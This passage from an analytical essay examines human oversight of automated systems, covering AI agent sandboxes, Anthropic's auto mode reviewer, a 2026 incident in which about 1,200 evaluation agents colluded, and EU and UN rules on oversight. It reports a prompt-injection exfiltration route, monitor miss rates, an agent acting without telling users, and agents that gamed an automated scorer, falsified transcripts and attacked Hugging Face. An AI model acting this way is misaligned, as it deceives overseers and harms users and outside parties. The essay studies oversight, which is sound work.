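But a sandbox can allow more than its designers realise. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers, so the designers put them on the sandbox's list of permitted addresses. An outside researcher reported that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent send a user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox enforced its list correctly, but the list didn't restrict which accounts at a permitted address could receive data. Anthropic then restricted the connection to the user's own session.

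Sandboxes also make it harder to watch the agent. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the rest of the user's system, which also keeps out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can retrieve a log afterwards, but Anthropic admits that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

An agent can still do harm with whatever the sandbox lets it use. It might ruin the files in its own folder, or write code that calculates tax and passes every test but charges customers the wrong amount. Tighter limits can prevent some of this. Cowork, for example, can let the agent read and change files but not delete them. But somebody still has to check whether the tax calculation is right.

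### Letting another model decide

Some tasks, such as updating a live website, need access that a sandbox would block. For these, Anthropic built *auto mode*, in which an AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026.

Actions that only read files, and changes inside the project folder, go ahead without review. A fast filter decides whether to allow or block other actions. If it blocks one, the reviewing model reconsiders it with more reasoning. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. This makes it harder for the agent, or an attacker's text, to persuade the reviewer to allow an action. But the reviewer may be unable to tell where the agent got a piece of information, such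 as the name of a job to be cancelled.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode was far better than the testers in this experiment. The table also suggests that people would be poor at catching auto mode's mistakes, since the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed.

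An early version of auto mode did worse on real mistakes, missing 17 per cent (about 9) of the 52 cases Anthropic had collected in which Claude went beyond what an employee had asked for. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic acknowledged that replacing careful manual approval with auto mode might be a step backwards.

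The same version blocked only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. Auto mode would block about 40 harmless actions and 8 dangerous ones, and let about 2 dangerous ones through. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

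A person may therefore see some of the 48 blocked actions but has no reason to look at the 2 that got through. A random sample of 100 allowed actions would have only about a 2 per cent chance of including one of them. Planting dangerous commands is a more efficient test, but it covers only the kinds of danger somebody has thought of.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the flagged sessions may not be typical.

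Outside companies have tested the system too, at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, devised attacks that led Anthropic to strengthen auto mode, and its miss rate on those attacks and a further hidden set then fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Trajectory Labs tested whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material could make agents do serious harm. None of its attacks worked against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent worked without a reviewer, so the test shows little about the reviewer. The result for OpenAI's Codex is more informative, because its automated reviewer cut the share of attacks that succeeded from about 19 to 6 per cent.

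Users don't always know when a machine is approving actions for them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* reports that Claude created an email draft without asking the researchers, who had chosen "Needs approval" in its settings. Most people would take that to mean their own approval, but an automated reviewer had allowed the draft, and Claude didn't tell the researchers. A draft is harmless, but a user who believes they are in the loop may see no need to check what the agent has done. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

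### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. An automated scorer judged the agents' answers in the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what happened for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

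About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, communicated between 7 and 13 July through a shared message board that nobody had authorised. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, the agents found a general way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the finding that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

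The sandboxes did not stop the agents from communicating with one another, and the test environment did not keep them away from another company's systems. If either limit had held, the agents might have done less harm. An agent working alone could not have drawn on the work of hundreds of others, and agents confined to the test environment could not have attacked anyone.

People could hardly have followed the agents by reading their messages as they were sent. Noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. That is about 10,000 a day, so one person reading around the clock would have had less than 9 seconds for each. More time would not have solved the problem either, because 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were falsified.

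The agents were active in Hugging Face's systems for four and a half days. A stop button helps during an attack only if the people who can press it know that their agents are attacking someone. By 22 July, OpenAI had publicly attributed the activity to its evaluation. The independent account of the agents' behaviour followed on 26 August.

The incident is also a warning about automated reviewers, because the agents devoted much of their effort to deceiving the automated scorer that decided whether to accept their work. Auto mode's reviewer has a different job, and hiding the agent's explanations from it removes one way to mislead it. But its tests used fixed sets of commands and attacks, so they could not show how it would perform against hundreds of agents that spent days looking for a weakness and shared what they learned.

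Even the investigators seem to have relied heavily on AI, since they used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided for its models. OpenAI did not pay them for the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and examine their training data.

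## Legal rules: requiring a human overseer or limiting the system

Companies that sell AI agents have mostly decided for themselves how people should supervise the agents, but in other fields lawmakers have begun to set the rules. They can require a competent person to watch the system and be able to stop it, or they can limit what the system may do. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has some of the most detailed rules on human overseers. Governments discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations have paid more attention to limits, such as how long a weapon may operate and over what area.

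### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include software that ranks job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or helps to decide asylum claims, and AI that keeps products such as lifts and machinery safe. Under Article 14, the company that supplies a high-risk system (the "provider") must design it so that people can effectively oversee it during use. The oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it (the "deployer") to carry out, or do both.

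Suppose a recruiter oversees software that scores 500 job applications and emails rejections to the lowest-ranked applicants. Article 14(4) lists what the recruiter must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies | Notice that it rejects everyone with a foreign degree |
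| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a high score can make a weak application look strong |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 80 isn't an 80 per cent chance of doing the job well |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview someone the software ranked last |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt the rejection emails |

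Clause (b) is unusual in naming a psychological effect, automation bias, but it requires only awareness of it. The laboratory research suggests that a recruiter could be fully aware of the bias and still defer to the software.

Clause (e) requires a stop button or something similar but doesn't set a time limit. If the software sends each rejection a second after scoring the application, the recruiter can stop later emails but can't recall the ones already sent. A court might decide that oversight this slow isn't "effective". A provider could avoid the question by holding the emails for a day, which would give a person enough time to intervene.

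Nothing in the list obliges the recruiter to approve each result, so a person on the loop can satisfy it.

Article 26 imposes matching duties on the deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 26 does not limit the number of cases for each overseer. Spending five minutes on each of the 500 applications would take about 42 hours. A recruiter given one afternoon lacks "necessary support" in any ordinary sense, but without a set limit, an inspector would have to make the case that the deployer had breached its duty.

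These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Regulators have therefore not yet shown how strictly they will read either article.

### Two people must confirm a match

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes comparing the faces of people in a crowd with a database. Article 14(5) puts humans in the loop by barring the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

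In an invented example, cameras scan 100,000 people, 10 of whom are on a watch list. The software recognises 9 of the 10 but wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 of the others. Each reviewer confirms 90 per cent of correct matches and 10 per cent of false ones.

| Who checks the matches | Correct matches confirmed | False matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 100 |
| One reviewer | 8.1 | 10 |
| Two reviewers who err independently | 7.3 | 1 |
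| Two reviewers who make the same errors | 8.1 | 10 |

If the reviewers' errors are independent, the second reviewer spares nine innocent people but loses about one correct match. Separate verification keeps one reviewer from copying the other, but both may well make the same mistake if they compare the same blurred image with the same photograph of a lookalike.

The two-person check also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum when the check is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of this technology, and a false match can lead to an arrest.

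### Green's objection

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies that require people to oversee public bodies' algorithms. He argues that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. For example, a welfare agency might struggle to defend letting an unreliable program cut off people's benefits. It can answer critics by adding an official to review the program's decisions, even if nobody has tested whether the official catches mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the agency can blame the official, much as the safety driver took the blame in Tempe.

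Green would shift the burden of proof to government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it forces design changes. The provider has to build a system that people can oversee, and can't comply just by telling the deployer to hire a careful person. A duty to let overseers understand and monitor the system would have given the Navy a reason to put live altitude on the *Vincennes*'s large screens before the shootdown. Green's criticism is therefore stronger against rules that only require a person to take part in a decision.

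The AI Act makes providers test high-risk systems against its requirements, but it doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch. A provider could therefore add explanations, warnings and a stop button, and still sell a system whose overseers miss most of its mistakes. Green's demand for evidence would fix this.

Courts can also apply limits on automated decisions when the human reviewer does little more than click "approve". European data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Such rulings protect people only after someone has brought a case, but this one gives lenders a reason to check how much their staff really decide.

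Another common arrangement lets software handle routine cases and refer unusual ones to a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that many systems have no mechanism for recognising unusual cases, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The Supervisor cites Babylon Health's symptom checker, used in Britain's health service, which failed to detect heart attacks. A doctor who reviewed only the cases referred by such a program would not see its errors in the cases it classed as routine.

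### Do overseers improve decisions?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). Participants made hiring or lending decisions, some with advice from an AI system that discriminated and others with advice from one designed to be fair.

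In one experiment, participants followed a discriminatory system's advice as often as a fair system's, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their decisions showed less gender bias with the fair system, although their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment suggests that fixing the software reduced discrimination more than adding a human overseer did. It doesn't show that oversight would fail if employers told overseers what to look for and gave them enough time.

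Green's own experiments also support this conclusion. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict the behaviour of criminal defendants awaiting trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's prediction still did worse than the algorithm, and could not reliably assess how accurate it was. They were not judges, though, and knew only a few facts about each defendant.

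Experienced staff with better information have done better at catching a system's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers who answered a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A program gave each case a risk score, but a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even when overriding one required a supervisor's approval. They could check the scores against information about the family and the allegation.

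The hotline study is evidence against any general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. It also suggests that requiring overseers to have information the machine's answer doesn't contain would be more useful than requiring "awareness" of automation bias. In hiring, that might mean reading the application before seeing its score. The Joint Research Centre's participants had a harder task, because discrimination may be visible only across many decisions, while a recruiter judges one applicant at a time.

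### Limiting the weapon and its surroundings

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. For weapons, a common demand has been "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 popularised in 2013. The phrase is vague, so researchers have tried to break it down into measures an army could carry out.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, is one of the most practical attempts. It was a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. It describes three sets of measures:

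- limits on the weapon's use, including its targets, duration and area, and a means of deactivating it
- control of the environment, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or by keeping them out with barriers and warnings
- human supervision, with the ability to intervene

A simple model illustrates how the measures work together. Suppose a weapon searches an area of A square kilometres with d civilian vehicles in each, mistakes a fraction f of them for targets, and has a supervisor who stops a fraction c of mistaken attacks. The expected number of mistaken attacks is then

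d × A × f × (1 − c).

Just Security imagined drones searching for scattered tanks. If there are 2 civilian vehicles per square kilometre and the drones mistake 1 in 1,000 of them for tanks, an unsupervised search of 3 square kilometres leads to an average of about 0.006 mistaken attacks, and a search of 314 square kilometres leads to about 0.63. In the larger search, a supervisor who stopped half of the mistakes would cut the average to about 0.31, while limiting the drones to a tenth of the area would cut it to about 0.063. Choosing a place with fewer civilian vehicles would also reduce mistaken attacks, as would restricting the drones to distinctive targets so that they mistake a smaller share of those vehicles.

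The measures also fail under different conditions. An enemy who jams the radio can keep a supervisor from intervening, but a time limit in the weapon's software still works. Keeping civilians out of the area helps even if the sensors misidentify everything. A supervisor may notice a problem that neither of the other measures was designed to handle, such as a convoy of refugees crossing the area. Using all three makes sense where a person has time to act.

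### Prohibitions, and control that varies with the weapon

Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would limit the targets, duration, area and scale of the rest, confine them to situations without civilians, and require effective supervision.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains the proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of illegal attacks. It would have to tell fighters from civilians and recognise when a fighter was wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire the weapons.

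For objects, the ICRC wants to allow attacks only on military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but may be carrying commuters again by the time a weapon reaches it. A tank is much less likely to change status. This limit would exclude some lawful targets, which is its main military drawback, but it would suit what sensors can recognise. It would not have prevented the downing of the Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot battery mistook the jet for a missile, which is also a military objective by nature.

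Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), argue that no single level of human control suits every weapon. They want people to prevent mistakes, to remain answerable for them, and to make the moral decision to use force. They would have a person choose the targets by default, but governments could agree on exceptions that depend on the weapon's task, its target and its surroundings. A ship's defence against incoming missiles, for example, might need only a human veto.

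Their approach doesn't require the impossible of an Aegis crew, and it still leaves the decision to attack someone's home to a human. But the same weapon can need different levels of control in different wars, as Patriot did, so an exception would have to specify how the weapon is used as well as which weapon it covers.

### What the UN experts agreed

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) decides by consensus. In 2023 the group called for limits on types of target and on the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. It then spent three years drafting "elements of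 an instrument", which it adopted on 4 September 2026, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) confirms.

The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) listed limits on "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". It also called for timely deactivation or self-destruction, and for a person to be involved before the system could significantly change its own mission. Like the AI Act, it mentioned automation bias by name, and it said states were to prevent it "as much as possible". Human Rights Watch (2026) found similar limits on scale, targets, time, space and number of engagements in the version the group considered in its last week.

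Delegates then argued over the wording. In the automatic transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), Singapore objected to a phrase that would have required people to be able to act on their judgement throughout an operation, pointing out that incoming threats can leave an air defence crew only seconds to respond. Israel argued that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its limits and the decision to activate it, without continuous supervision. The ICRC agreed that the law doesn't always require direct control of the weapon, but said that people must control its effects.

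That seems the right distinction for fast defensive weapons, which must be controlled mainly through limits. But it makes the limits more important, and delegates disagreed about whether they should be compulsory. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, whereas Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional. A revision by the group's chair had also removed the reference to the number of engagements, which the ICRC and several countries wanted restored.

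The chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the adopted report describes which weapons it covers, requires "control and human judgement", and lists measures for exercising them. He did not list the limits individually. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. The group removed references to ethics, to weapons' design and development, and to their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In August the ICRC had called predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control. The ICRC had also asked the group to add its ban on targeting people.

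As the ICRC told delegates, the measures also didn't specify how large an area a weapon may search or for how long. A single maximum could hardly suit both a ship in mid-ocean and a battery near a town, but without any maximum, even a very wide limit could comply, as it could under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

The group was more precise about who selects the target. Before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said for the record that a "specific group of targets" in the text means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If people specify only a category and the machine picks objects within it, the weapon counts as autonomous. This resembles the Pentagon's distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank, and it is similarly unclear how it applies to a formation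 that has since scattered.

Sari (2026) argues that users of an autonomous weapon can't fully meet their duty to verify a target when they activate the weapon. They leave some of the checking to the machine, and the looser the limits on the weapon, the more can change before it attacks.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The treaty's parties met in Geneva from 16 November until early on the 21st to decide what to do with the experts' text. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting such negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

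The conference gave the expert group another two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. The conference's president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group is to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

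| Country | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiate a protocol now; more discussion won't settle the remaining disputes |
| Ukraine | Supports or would accept a protocol |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support, within the convention |
| China | A mandate that all parties accept; supports developing rules within the convention |
| Turkey | No binding instrument, and no new legal standards |
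| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own methods of control |
| United States | Opposes binding rules |

The positions of the UK, China, Turkey and Russia come from their statements in September. Ukraine's position is notable because it uses autonomous drones in a war for its survival. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report relaying The Guardian, also says Russia was prolonging the talks to prevent stricter limits. China's position is less clear, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes a rhetorical commitment to human control that leaves ample room for interpretation. American delegations have consistently opposed fixed phrases such as "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

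Support for binding rules is broad, though the counts vary. In September, 76 states favoured negotiations, including 70 of the treaty's 128 parties. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 supporters of a treaty at the conference. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, Anews reports. But the treaty's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

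The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, as opponents of new rules point out. A commander who releases one in a crowded town can't defend an indiscriminate attack by blaming the software. But the existing rules are general, so two lawyers could disagree about how long the same drone may search. Specific limits would settle some of these disagreements before an attack.

Supporters could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. They could probably agree on stronger rules there, perhaps including the ICRC's bans. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so Russia and the United States could stay out. The consensus process might eventually produce rules that cover both countries, but winning their agreement may weaken the rules so much that they change little.

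### What could an inspector verify?

Someone has to be able to check compliance, whether the law requires a human overseer or limits the system. Physical and numerical requirements are the easiest to check.

| Requirement | What an inspector could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button | Press it and time the response | Whether anyone would press it in time |
| Trained overseer with authority | Training records and past overrides | Whether the overseer examines cases properly |
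| Two people confirm a match | Logs naming both people | Whether they judged it independently |
| Awareness of automation bias | Responses to planted errors | Performance on errors nobody thought to plant |
| Limit on area or duration | Test whether the weapon stops at the limit | Whether it uses the same settings in combat |
| Limit on number of engagements | Count shots in tests and logs | Whether each target was lawful |
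| Limit on types of target | Present decoys and civilian objects | Mistakes in unfamiliar surroundings |

The AI Act requires the logs of biometric identification systems to identify the people who verified a match, so an inspector could find a pair who confirmed 200 matches in ten minutes. For other overseers, testing whether they catch planted errors would reveal more than checking their training certificates, but a small test can mislead. If a recruiter catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 48 to 85 per cent. Catching 140 of 200 would narrow the range to between 63 and 76 per cent. The Act doesn't require such a test, though a regulator could reasonably ask for one as evidence that oversight is effective.

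Limiting the weapon itself has the advantage that whether it stops at a boundary doesn't depend on how tired its operator is. An army could change a software limit the day after an inspection, but physical limits are harder to alter. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour with a 20-minute battery can't travel more than about 33 kilometres, and one with a single warhead can't make a second attack. An inspector could verify both limits without seeing secret code, but couldn't tell from them what the drone would target.

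No outside body would carry out these inspections under the experts' drafts. Under the AI Act, national authorities can demand documents and fine companies, whereas the December 2025 draft on weapons left investigations to each state's "internal mechanisms". The armed forces that used a weapon would keep the logs that could show whether it stayed within its area and whether anyone tried to stop it.
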